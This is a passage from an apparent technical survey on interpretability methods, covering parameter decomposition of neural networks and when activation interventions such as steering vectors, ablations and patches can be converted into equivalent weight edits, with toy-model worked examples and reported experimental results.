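4. Train the parts and the importances so that the output stays the same whatever the values of $r_c$. At the same time, a penalty on $\sum_c |g_c|^p$ pushes the importances towards zero.

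The fourth step requires the model's output to stay the same whichever unimportant parts are removed, not only when all of them are removed at once. Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why. Suppose someone creates a separate part for every training text, and adds one last part so that the sum equals the original weights. Each text's part reproduces the model's output on that text without the others. With only one part switched on at a time, this decomposition reproduces every output, but it is a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. It fails when the parts for other texts can stay on in any combination, because they interfere with the output.

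In the toy model, component A's matrix swaps the two coordinates, and one way to divide it is

$$W_A=P_1+P_2,\qquad P_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$P_1$ copies the second coordinate into the first, and $P_2$ copies the first into the second.

| Part removed | Output on first prompt, (2, 1) | Output on second prompt, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
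| None | 6 | 2 |
| $P_1$ | 5 | 1 |
| $P_2$ | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 1 |

$P_1$ matters on both prompts. $P_2$ has importance 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, because the first coordinate there is 0 and leaves $P_2$ nothing to copy.

### A weight ablation that depends on the input

Deleting $P_2$ from the stored weights would be an ordinary weight edit, and it would lower the output on the first prompt to 4. Parameter decomposition removes $P_2$ only on the second prompt, where removing it doesn't change the output. The method removes part of a weight matrix, but which part it removes depends on the input. In a language model, this choice changes from token to token, so a single forward pass uses a different version of the matrix at each position.

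This does not fit the division between weight edits made before a run and activation interventions made during it. An intervention on either weights or activations can make the same change on every input or vary with the input, and weights can also be changed during a run.

A hook could also produce the same run. With masks $m_{c,t}$ at position $t$, and leaving the remainder $\Delta$ in place, the masked matrix gives

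$$W'_t x_t = W x_t-\sum_c (1-m_{c,t})\,(v_c\cdot x_t)\,u_c ,$$

so subtracting the sum from the matrix's output has the same effect. The decomposition supplies the directions $u_c$ and $v_c$, which an experimenter who starts from activations would have to find in some other way.

In the formula, removing a part completely sets its contribution to zero, which is itself a choice of replacement value. Bushnaq and colleagues are therefore only partly right that working on parameters avoids having to choose one, such as zero or the mean, for an ablated activation. For important parts, this choice can matter as much as in any other ablation, but it matters little for unimportant parts because training also requires the output to stay the same for every value between zero and the usual one.

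### Toy networks with known answers

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Each of its components was a full set of weights for the network. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output, kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and trained their sum to match the original network's output. A further penalty favoured low-rank components that spanned few layers.

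Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the correct decomposition. One network compressed 5 input features into 2 numbers and then reconstructed them, and a larger one compressed 40 features into 10. A column of the weight matrix matters only when its feature is present, so each column should be a component. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were only 89 and 94 per cent as long. Another network used 50 neurons to compute $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, though some components also contained part of a second function. More of this overlap occurred when the neurons were spread over two layers.

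In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-size components with rank-one parts of single matrices, called subcomponents. It also replaced the gradient scores with a small trained network for each subcomponent, which predicts its importance from $v_c\cdot x$. During training, SPD draws each mask at random between the predicted importance and 1. Over many steps, this samples a wide range of combinations of masks, and researchers don't have to specify in advance how many subcomponents an input needs.

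The lengths now came within about 1 per cent of the right values on the feature-squeezing networks. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the smaller network, SPD found the expected five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, whereas APD failed. SPD also worked on a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons. But its results on the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random seed, and the right way to group subcomponents into larger mechanisms was obvious only because the answers were known.

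The two methods disagreed about the output matrix of the 50-neuron network. APD divided it into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network used together on every input, effectively a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD kept a badly chosen number of components. Braun and colleagues had accepted APD's answer, even though this network is far simpler than any language model.

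### Decomposing language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers. Their importance function can attend to other tokens, because the same token may matter at one position and not at another. They first decomposed a two-layer model that must find an earlier copy of the last token and predict the token that followed it. Five of the six query, key and value matrices had one active subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix had 11, probably because it must carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. The decomposition recovered the expected two-step circuit.

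They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active subcomponents. A few in the first MLP were specific to one athlete. Permanently removing their directions from the original weights made the correct sport much less probable for that athlete but had little effect on the prediction for the other. The edited model still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

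With so little data, most of the weights go unused, and training can fill them with computation that the original model never performed. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time. They describe their evaluation as qualitative and limited to small models, and note that the right decomposition is hard to establish even for a toy transformer.

The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first to cover a whole language model trained on ordinary text. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every matrix except the embedding and unembedding, 24 in all. Random masks test the average case and can miss rare combinations that do great damage, so VPD also searches for the most harmful masks within the allowed range by gradient ascent. Another penalty discourages subcomponents that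 are important very often, because some had turned out to do two unrelated jobs.

Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, and each token position needed 205 on average. The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. Small differences in loss can represent a lot of training, so the last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

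| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks on the less important subcomponents | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore leave out much of what the model learned. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an earlier dictionary of 16 million directions, which recovered 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

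In one example, the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". A search that kept only important subcomponents and switched off the rest found 14 that were enough to predict the bracket. This small circuit failed the harsher test with adversarial masks, and a search that included such masks kept 158 subcomponents. Removing the two subcomponents that contributed most to the bracket from the original model lowered its probability to 0.046, and the model shifted its prediction to other delimiters.

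Many subcomponents also span several attention heads. In one layer, a single pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens across the heads. Ablating heads one at a time would reveal only pieces of this mechanism.

Proponents of this approach also expect explanations to help with control, because a description made of weights identifies what an editor would change. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They kept its $v_c$, which determines when it acts, and replaced its $u_c$ with a vector that raises the score of "o", so that the model would write ":o". Low-rank adapters trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than this hand edit on nearby text but larger ones elsewhere. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects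 on both. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, and suggest that hand edits may be useful when training data is scarce or the edit has to be interpretable.

### Cost, scale and uniqueness

Each APD component was as large as the network, so the memory needed could grow with the square of the parameter count. In response, Braun and colleagues argued that most mechanisms should have low rank, and that explaining a whole network with dictionaries would mean training one for every layer and then working out how they connect. Rank-one subcomponents solved much of the memory problem, but VPD needs a large importance function, a transformer with eight layers of width 2,048. By the usual count, these layers hold about 400 million weights, six times as many as the model being explained.

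The clearest limitation is scale, since 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues hope for better importance functions and searches for harmful masks. They also propose decomposing a model on only the kind of text under study, which would take less compute but would miss mechanisms that the model doesn't use on such text.

It is also unclear whether the parts are unique. For both toy prompts, the ReLU in component B is on, so the output is the sum of the two coordinates of the stream after A. Here are two other ways to divide A's matrix:

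$$W_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In each division, the second part adds to one coordinate exactly what it takes from the other, so removing it leaves the outputs at 6 and 2. Both divisions need only one part per prompt, fewer than $P_1$ and $P_2$, and these prompts give no reason to prefer one to the other. More varied inputs can rule out some alternatives, but more than one division may still meet the criteria.

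SPD's results also depend on its settings. In the 50-neuron network, when the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD split the output block into roughly one part per function, much as APD had. The reconstruction error also rose, so a careful user would have noticed the problem.

Bushnaq and colleagues' best evidence against arbitrary splitting comes from running VPD with between half and four times the usual number of available subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This shows that the count is stable, but not that every run finds the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how simple a part is.

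Adversarial search also shows that some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. If many inactive mechanisms each add a little noise that normally cancels out, an adversary could remove only the mechanisms whose noise is negative and leave a large positive error. They therefore make the adversary use the same choices of $r_c$ for every text in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults. They think a decomposition should withstand the ablations that people would actually make on the inputs those people care about, but they haven't settled how much robustness that requires.

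## The case that the two are one family: exact and approximate conversions

A hook can reproduce the input-dependent weight ablations of parameter decomposition, so the line between editing weights and editing activations is less sharp than the two names suggest. Researchers who treat them as one family, such as Xu and colleagues, write both as

$$h' = (W+\Delta W)\,h + (b+\Delta b),$$

where $h$ goes into a linear map and $h'$ comes out. A weight edit supplies $\Delta W$, and a steering vector supplies $\Delta b$. But the formula describes a single linear map, and it changes that map in the same way at every token of every text. An intervention that does not fit this description may have no equivalent weight edit.

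### From a weight edit to a hook and back

Any edit to a linear map can run as a hook. Since

$$(W+\Delta W)x + b = (Wx+b) + \Delta W x,$$

the hook only has to take the module's input, multiply it by $\Delta W$ and add the result to the module's output:

```
def edit(module, inputs, output):
    return output + inputs[0] @ dW.T
```

The two versions give the same output on every input, apart from rounding. Low-rank adapters run this way until someone merges them into the weights. An edit to several matrices needs a hook on each one.

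In the first section, changing the upper right entry of component A's matrix from 1 to 2 gave outputs of 7, 3 and 9 on three prompts. A hook that always adds $(1,0)$ to the stream after A gives 7, 3 and 7. To match the weight edit, the hook must add $(x_2, 0)$, where $x_2$ is the second coordinate of A's input.

The reverse conversion has conditions. Suppose a hook applies a rule $f$ to the output of a module that computes $Wx+b$. An equivalent edit has to satisfy $W'x+b' = f(Wx+b)$ for every $x$. If the rule multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, $f(y)=My+c$, the solution is

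$$W'=MW,\qquad b'=Mb+c .$$

Such a rule is called affine. If the module's output can take any value, no other kind of rule satisfies the equation, because the left side is itself affine in $x$. For a rule that acts on a module's input, the new matrix is $WM$ and the new bias is $b+Wc$, and every matrix that takes the same input needs the corresponding change.

### Constant vectors and ablated components

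The simplest case is a hook that adds a constant vector at every position. Adding $s$ to the stream after an MLP is the same as adding $s$ to the MLP's output bias. In the toy model, a bias of $(1,0)$ on A gives 7, 3 and 7, the same as the hook. A constant added to an attention head's value vectors also becomes an output bias, because each row of the attention pattern sums to 1 and so leaves the constant unchanged.

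*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) says that steering with a constant vector cannot be absorbed into weights, which seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. The disagreement is about whether biases count as weights. A matrix that sends $x$ to $s$ sends $2x$ to $2s$, so it cannot add the same $s$ to both. It can produce a constant vector only if some fixed linear combination of the input's entries has the same nonzero value on every input. Otherwise the constant needs a bias. Llama and Gemma have no biases in these layers, so an exact conversion requires adding one, which changes the architecture as well as the parameter values.

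A bias also acts on every token, including those in the prompt. So steering only after the prompt, or only at the first few positions, is not equivalent to changing a bias, even in a model that has biases.

Zero ablation can easily be done as a weight edit. Setting a head's slice of $W_O$ to zero removes the head, and setting $W_{\text{out}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ to zero removes an MLP. To remove one hidden unit, the researcher only needs to set its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to zero. For mean ablation, the researcher also adds the mean to the output bias. With A's matrix at zero and a bias of $(1,1)$, the toy model gives 5 and 3 on its first two prompts, as it did when a hook inserted the mean. The same edit works for the constant that optimal ablation finds. It doesn't work if the researcher uses a separate mean for each position or draws a new replacement for every run.

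### Removing a direction from the whole stream

Directional ablation replaces a vector $h$ with $Ph$, where $P=I-vv^\top$ and $v$ is a unit vector along the direction to remove, such as one that tracks whether a text is in verse. To remove this direction from the output of one matrix $W$, an editor can store $PW = W - vv^\top W$ in place of $W$. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* gives this formula for embedding a projection in weights.

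A researcher who wants the direction gone from the whole stream can use hooks that apply $P$ to the starting vector and again after every addition. Let $x$ be the stream at some point in this run and $f(x)$ what the next component writes. The next value of the stream is

$$P\big(x+f(x)\big) = Px + Pf(x) = x + Pf(x).$$

The last step holds because $x$ has already been projected by $P$, and projecting it again changes nothing. The model with hooks is therefore equivalent to one whose components write $Pf(x)$ directly. To build that model, the editor replaces $W_E$ with $PW_E$, every $W_O$ with $PW_O$, every $W_{\text{out}}$ with $PW_{\text{out}}$ and every output bias $b$ with $Pb$. Models that add a learned vector for each position need those vectors projected too.

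The equality holds through normalization and nonlinear functions. Both versions give every component exactly the same input, so normalization divides by the same $\sigma$ and every neuron computes the same value. The matrices that read from the stream are unchanged.

Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Projecting a direction out of that matrix changes the unembedding as well as the starting vectors. The final normalization can reintroduce some of the direction when it multiplies the coordinates by unequal gains, and the reintroduced part would affect the logits if the unembedding were not projected. An exact conversion therefore requires separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

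In the toy model, the output depends on whether the edit covers every site. Let $v=(0,1)$, so that ablation sets the second coordinate to zero. On the first prompt, ablating only after A leaves $(3,0)$, so B reads 0 and the output is 3. Ablating at every site changes the starting vector from $(2,1)$ to $(2,0)$. A then writes $(0,2)$, which the next hook removes, and the output is 2. Projecting the starting vectors, A's matrix and B's output vector also gives 2. If an editor projects A's matrix but not the starting vectors, the second coordinate keeps its initial 1, B adds 1, and the output is 4.

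### What the skip connection prevents

Projection is a special case because applying it twice is the same as applying it once. On the first prompt, a hook that doubles the second coordinate of the stream after A changes $(3,3)$ to $(3,6)$, and the output is 9. If we instead double the second row of A's matrix, A writes $(1,4)$, the stream becomes $(3,5)$, and the output is 8. The outputs differ because the hook also doubles the 1 that was in the second coordinate before A. That 1 bypasses A through the skip connection, so editing A's matrix cannot affect it.

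| Hook, on the first prompt | Output | Edit to the matrices that write | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (1, 0) after A | 7 | bias (1, 0) on A | 7 |
| Replace A's output with zero | 3 | A's matrix set to zero | 3 |
| Replace A's output with the mean, (1, 1) | 5 | A's matrix set to zero, bias (1, 1) | 5 |
| Remove (0, 1) at every site | 2 | projection of everything that writes | 2 |
| Remove (0, 1) only after A | 3 | projection of A's matrix | 4 |
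| Double the second coordinate after A | 9 | second row of A's matrix doubled | 8 |

Zhu and Khalili (2026) identify the same obstacle in *WAQS*, a method for folding steering rules into weights. A linear map applied to the residual stream also transforms the skip path, which has no weight matrix to absorb the change, so a researcher has to keep the hook. With a full $d\times d$ matrix, the hook requires a number of operations proportional to $d^2$ for every token at every steered layer, or to $rd$ if the matrix has low rank $r$.

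One can also try editing the later components. If the map $M$ has an inverse and the model has no normalization, one can multiply every later reading matrix by $M$ on the right and every later writing matrix by $M^{-1}$ on the left. The edited model then carries the same information in different coordinates. In the toy model, B would read double the second coordinate, its output vector would stay $(1,0)$, and the output would be 9.

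In a real transformer, normalization prevents this method from working for most maps, because the edited model would normalize $h$ where the hooked model normalizes $Mh$, and the two vectors usually have different lengths. Rotations preserve length, so rotating before or after root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size without subtracting a mean) gives the same result, provided the editor first folds the gains into the reading matrices. A projection has no inverse, so this method cannot in general remove a direction at only one site.

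### Rules that no fixed edit can reproduce

A patch uses information from a donor prompt, which the weights of the recipient's run don't contain. Patching the toy model's first prompt gives different outputs for different donors, whereas an edited model gives the same output every time it runs that prompt. If the donor vector never changes and the hook inserts it at every position, the patch is just a constant replacement, which an editor can reproduce like mean ablation. (A patch that always writes the same value along one direction becomes a rank-one edit plus a bias.)

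Position is another obstacle to converting an activation edit into a weight edit, because an edited matrix acts at every token. Edits to the input embeddings are exceptions. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so changing the fifth of these vectors is the same as adding a constant to the starting vector at the fifth position. Changing one token's embedding likewise adds a constant wherever that token occurs. Neither edit can reproduce an intervention at the fifth position after block 10, or one at the last token of the prompt, whose position varies.

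The existing matrices also cannot exactly reproduce rules that are not affine, such as adding a vector only when a projection exceeds a threshold, or rescaling a steered activation to its original length. New neurons could implement some threshold rules, but they would enlarge the model.

### Missing biases, output normalization and newer designs

The conversions so far assumed that a component's output matrix writes straight to the stream. In models that normalize each component's output, such as Gemma 3, the component writes $\gamma\odot n(Wa)$, where $a$ is the input to the output matrix $W$ and $n$ divides a vector by its size. A hook that acts before this normalization can still become an edit to $W$. A hook that acts on the vector added to the stream usually can't, because the only parameters after $n$ are the gains $\gamma$, which scale each coordinate separately. RMSNorm also has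 no bias that could hold a steering vector.

Directional ablation shows the difficulty. Removing the direction $\gamma\odot v$ from the output of $W$ keeps $v$ out of what the component writes, since $v\cdot(\gamma\odot Wa) = (\gamma\odot v)\cdot Wa$. But it also shortens the vector that enters $n$, so normalization enlarges everything else the component writes. A hook after the normalization would remove $v$ and leave the rest at its original size.

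In DeepSeek-V4, which has parallel streams, projecting $v$ out of everything that writes to the streams is still equivalent to ablating $v$ with hooks on all of them. In the update $X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_lF_l(A_lX_l)$, the matrices $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ mix whole streams with one another but never mix the coordinates within a stream. If no starting vector or layer output has a component along $v$, no mixture of them has one either. However, a fixed bias no longer adds a fixed steering vector, because $C_l$ multiplies whatever a layer writes, including its bias, and depends partly on the input.

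### How complicated a steering rule can be

A constant steering vector gives every activation the same push, whether or not it already shows the desired behaviour. Some newer methods train a probe that scores how strongly an activation $x$ expresses a concept, then move $x$ in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$T(x)=x+\alpha\,\nabla f(x).$$

Here $f$ is the probe's score and $\alpha$ is a fixed strength. The push now depends on $x$, which seems to require extra computation for every token. Zhu and Khalili show that quadratic probes are an exception. For

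$$f(x)=x^\top W_p x+w_p^\top x+b_p$$

with a symmetric matrix $W_p$, the gradient is $2W_px+w_p$, so

$$T(x)=(I+2\alpha W_p)\,x+\alpha w_p .$$

This rule is affine, so an editor can compute it once and store it.

They also prove that no other smooth probe has this property. Assume that $f$ has continuous second derivatives and that $T$ is affine for some $\alpha\neq 0$. Then $\nabla f(x)=(T(x)-x)/\alpha$ is affine too, being a difference of affine functions divided by a constant. The derivative of an affine function is constant, so the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ is some constant matrix $H$. A function with constant second derivatives has the form

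$$f(x)=\tfrac12x^\top Hx+c^\top x+b,$$

which is a polynomial of degree at most two. A neural network with curved activation functions used as a probe will therefore need a hook however cleverly someone programs it.

The theorem covers steps of fixed strength along the gradient of a score. Other affine rules, such as rotations, are just as easy to store. Even with a quadratic probe, the rule is no longer affine if the method follows the gradient of the probe's probability instead of its raw score, or rescales the gradient to a fixed length.

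Where the absorption is exact depends on what surrounds the steered activation:

| Steered activation | Exact edit |
|---|---|
| Output of a linear map $Wh+b$, before it joins the stream | $W'=(I+2\alpha W_p)W$ and $b'=(I+2\alpha W_p)b+\alpha w_p$ |
| Input of a linear map | $W'=W(I+2\alpha W_p)$ and $b'=b+\alpha Ww_p$, in every matrix that reads this input |
| Output of a normalization, using its own gains | $\gamma'=\gamma\odot(1+2\alpha q)$, only if $W_p$ is diagonal with entries $q$, with the constant $\alpha w_p$ as a bias |
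| Residual stream | none in general |

For a site just after normalization, an editor can also use the second row and change the next matrices, which are the query, key and value matrices before attention or both input matrices of a gated MLP. This works for any symmetric $W_p$. Zhu and Khalili describe the result as a standard model file that needs no special code, but for a model without biases, such as the Llama 2 they tested, this is true only if the software accepts the added bias.

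They also explain when a constant vector is enough. Suppose activations with and without the concept follow normal distributions with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$. The best probe then has the gradient

$$\Sigma_+^{-1}(\mu_+-x)-\Sigma_-^{-1}(\mu_--x).$$

If the covariances are equal, $x$ cancels and a constant remains. If both covariances are the identity matrix, that constant is the difference of means. The quadratic term matters only when the two groups differ in spread as well as average.

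Zhu and Khalili tested whether varying the push from example to example matters in practice by steering one attention head of Llama 2 7B towards truthful answers. They multiplied the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, so that evasive answers would not score well. The quadratic rule scored 20.4. When they replaced its varying push with the average push over the training examples, the score fell to 13.5, about the same as a linear probe's 13.3. Difference of means, which also uses a constant vector, scored 18.8, so a better constant vector achieved most of the quadratic rule's lead over the linear probe.

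### Small changes and the best site for a hook

Training changes many matrices at once, so exact conversions do not show whether simple hooks could replace fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues approach this question by comparing small changes. In a gated MLP, write $a_g=W_gh$, $a_u=W_uh$ and $m=\phi(a_g)\odot a_u$, so that the output is $W_dm$. Adding a small $\Delta h$ to the MLP's input changes the output by approximately

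$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot(W_g\Delta h)+\phi(a_g)\odot(W_u\Delta h)\big].$$

Small changes to the three matrices change it by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m+W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot(\Delta W_g h)+\phi(a_g)\odot(\Delta W_u h)\big].$$

The brackets have the same form, but the term $(\Delta W_d)m$ has no counterpart when a hook acts before the MLP. In the toy model, for example, component B always writes a multiple of $(1,0)$, whatever is added to its input. Changing its output vector to $(1,1)$ makes it write to the second coordinate too.

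The comparison is about the form of the changes. For a single input, some $\Delta h$ added before a full-sized MLP may well produce the same output as the weight change, but the hook would need a different $\Delta h$ for the next input. A hook after the MLP can add the missing term directly.

Adila and colleagues then argue for moving the hook to the end of the block, after the skip connection is added to the MLP's output. Adding a constant vector has the same effect at either site, but the sites differ when the hook computes its addition from the activation it receives. A hook after the MLP receives only the MLP's output, while a hook after the block receives the whole stream, including attention's contribution. In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 per cent as long as the block's output, which they take as a sign of how much the earlier site misses. Length is an indirect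 measure, since fine-tuning need not change the parts of the stream in proportion to their size.

A linear hook after the block can also approximate any linear hook after the MLP. The derived error is small if tokens with similar MLP outputs also have similar residual streams.

They also prove that weight edits and hooks after the block express different functions. Take a block that computes $x+W_2F(x)$, where the hidden features $F(x)$ are nonlinear and stay fixed. Editing $W_2$ changes how the block uses the features but leaves $x$ itself untouched. A linear hook after the block multiplies the sum, so it changes $x$ and $W_2F(x)$ together. With both, the block computes

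$$(I+D)\big(x+(W_2+\Delta W)F(x)\big),$$

where $D$ is the hook's matrix. To obtain any desired combination $Ax+BF(x)$, set $D=A-I$ and $\Delta W=A^{-1}B-W_2$, which requires only that $A$ has an inverse. (The printed proof inverts $A-I$ at this step, but the conclusion holds once $A$ takes its place.)

In the toy model, let the stream after A be $(a,b)$. B turns the output into $a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, and suppose we want $2a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$. Editing B's output vector can rescale only the ReLU term. A linear hook after B can double the sum and subtract $b$, which gives the desired function only when $b$ is not negative. Halving B's output and then doubling the first coordinate of the stream gives the desired function for all $a$ and $b$.

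In their main experiments, Adila and colleagues trained a rank-8 linear adapter after every block and compared it with full fine-tuning on six reasoning benchmarks. The adapters' average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters. LoRA did worse than the adapters on Llama 3.2 1B, where it fell short of full fine-tuning by 2.2 points and the adapters by 0.2. It did better on Qwen 3 4B, where it used about ten times as many parameters as the adapters and exceeded full fine-tuning by 0.8 points, while the adapters fell short by 0.9.

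Models with similar accuracy may still compute different functions. These adapters also can't generally be folded into the existing weights, because they multiply the whole stream, including the skip path, which is the same property that makes the end of the block such a flexible site. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may fail for large changes. They also changed both the site within the block and the number of layers relative to earlier steering methods, so their results don't isolate the benefit of the site.

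Training weights and adapters together brought smaller gains than the proof might suggest. Without constraints, the two learned much the same changes. When Adila and colleagues forced the outputs of the two into perpendicular subspaces, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose to 24.4 per cent in Gemma 3 1B, compared with 23.8 per cent for a larger LoRA adapter alone. On Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, the combination reached 59.3 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B, below the larger LoRA adapter's 64.3 per cent.

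### Approximate conversions in both directions

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn trained weight changes into steering vectors. They scale a change by a strength $s$, so that $W(s)=W+s\,\Delta W$, and track how the stream $h$ at one layer moves as $s$ increases from zero:

$$h(x,s)\approx h(x,0)+s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x,0).$$

The derivative is a direction in the residual stream, but it differs from prompt to prompt. Averaging it over many prompts gives one fixed steering vector. Adding the vectors for several behaviours approximates the effect of making several weight changes at once.

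The approximation loses accuracy when the stream doesn't move in a straight line as $s$ grows. This error is at most

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \sup\left|\frac{\partial^2 h_i}{\partial s^2}\right|,$$

with the supremum over strengths between 0 and $s$. Averaging introduces another error, which grows with the variation between prompts.

The earlier toy edit illustrates the averaging error. If the upper right entry of A's matrix is $1+s$, the derivative of the stream after A with respect to $s$ is $(x_2,0)$, which equals $(1,0)$ on the first two prompts and $(3,0)$ on the third. Averaging over the first two gives the steering vector $(1,0)$, which matches the weight edit on both but again gives 7 instead of 9 on the third. The stream after A is linear in $s$, so the whole discrepancy comes from the choice of prompts.

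Kunda and colleagues tested the method on three models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters to make the models answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in ornate language, and tried every combination. Adding the adapters' weight changes together produced the requested styles 78.2 per cent of the time. Steering vectors derived from such changes and applied at one layer did so 42.6 per cent of the time. A merging procedure that adds trained correction terms to keep the second derivatives small raised these figures to 79.9 per cent for the weight changes and 46.4 per cent for the steering vectors. The best of five other steering methods reached 30.3 per cent.

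The derived vectors were better than those from the usual methods, but they lost much of the effect of the weight changes. They kept the most for ornate language, scoring 53.6 per cent compared with 70.6 for the merged adapters, and the least for analogies, scoring 19.8 per cent compared with 74.8. The adapters acted in every layer and the vectors in only one, so the gap reflects both that difference and the approximation error.

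Sun and colleagues convert steering vectors into weight edits. For each component, they compute a rank-one edit $\lambda\,u\,k^\top$ from a formula, without training. The vector $u$ points along the steering direction, $k$ makes the edit respond to relevant inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the component's share of a limited total strength. By design, the edit's effect varies with the input, whereas the original vector would add the same amount every time.

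### Prompts as weight updates

An instruction in the prompt changes behaviour without any edit or hook. It reaches later tokens through attention, which changes the vectors that the MLPs receive. Dherin and colleagues (2025) showed that for a single token in a simple transformer block, changing the MLP's parameters can replace the instruction exactly. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the designs of current models.

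Let $v_C$ be the stream after attention when the instruction is present and $v$ the stream without it. Write $z_C$ and $z$ for their normalized versions. The edit has to do two jobs. It must first make the MLP respond to $z$ as it would to $z_C$. Each input matrix $W$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(z_C-z)\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2},$$

which gives $(W+\Delta W)z=Wz_C$. This is the ROME formula from the section on editing weights, with $C$ set to the identity matrix, $z$ as the key and $Wz_C$ as the desired value. The skip connection still carries $v$ instead of $v_C$, so the MLP's output must also supply the difference $v_C-v$. How it can do so depends on the design.

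| Design of the block | Source of the missing $v_C-v$ |
|---|---|
| MLP with an output bias | a change to the bias |
| No bias, as in Llama and Falcon | a rank-one change to the output matrix |
| Normalized MLP output with gains, as in Gemma | a change to the gains, provided no entry of the normalized output is zero |
| Several expert MLPs, as in Mixtral | a change to the output of each active expert, scaled by the experts' combined weighting |
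| Attention and MLP side by side, as in GPT-J | a change to the MLP's output, with its input matrices left alone |
| Normalized MLP output without gains | none, because the output always has the same length |

For a model with many layers, the algorithm records the stream at every layer in a run with the instruction. It then edits the first block to match, computes the edited block's output, and moves on to the next block. Goldwaser and colleagues tested it on Gemma 3 1B with an instruction to give a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the edited model chose the same tokens without the instruction as the original model did with it. With less precise 16-bit numbers, agreement fell to 87.5 per cent, because the change to the gains involves division by very small numbers. A more stable version of the edit restored full agreement.

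These edits are exact, but they are not equivalent weight edits in the sense used so far, because Goldwaser and colleagues compute a new set for every generated token, and each set only has to be right for one input. That requirement is easy to meet, since a rank-one change can give a matrix any desired output for a single nonzero input. They therefore note that the result does not show that transformers process prompts by making such updates.

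*Transmuting prompts into weights* tries to replace the changing edits with a fixed one. For the bias, the constant with the smallest squared error is the average difference between activations with and without the instruction. This gives a reason for difference-of-means steering, at least when the prompts differ only in the instruction. For the input matrices, the fixed edit is the least-squares fit to the individual edits. Gemma has no output bias to hold the average difference, so the method fits a change to the MLP's output matrix instead and adjusts the target of that fit for the normalization that follows.

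When the omitted instruction was to add or multiply three single-digit numbers, the fixed edit reached 100 per cent accuracy after ten examples. For translating single French words, it scored 92.7 per cent, compared with 97.4 per cent for the original model with the instruction. For naming the capital of a country, it scored 47.6 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent. Accuracy on the invented dictionary described earlier fell to 42.7 per cent when the questions were reworded.

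## Does a successful activation intervention show what the model computes?

An intervention can change a model's output as predicted without working the way the researcher thinks. Suppose that patching along one direction in an MLP makes GPT-2 output "John" instead of "Mary". Some researchers take this as evidence that the model represents the relevant information along that direction and uses it on ordinary prompts. Others reply that the patch may have created an activation the model never produces by itself, and that later layers may respond to it through connections that play no part in ordinary runs. The changed output fits both explanations. Researchers need to know which is right to explain why GPT-2 normally outputs "Mary", but not to make it output "John".

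### How a patch can create its own effect

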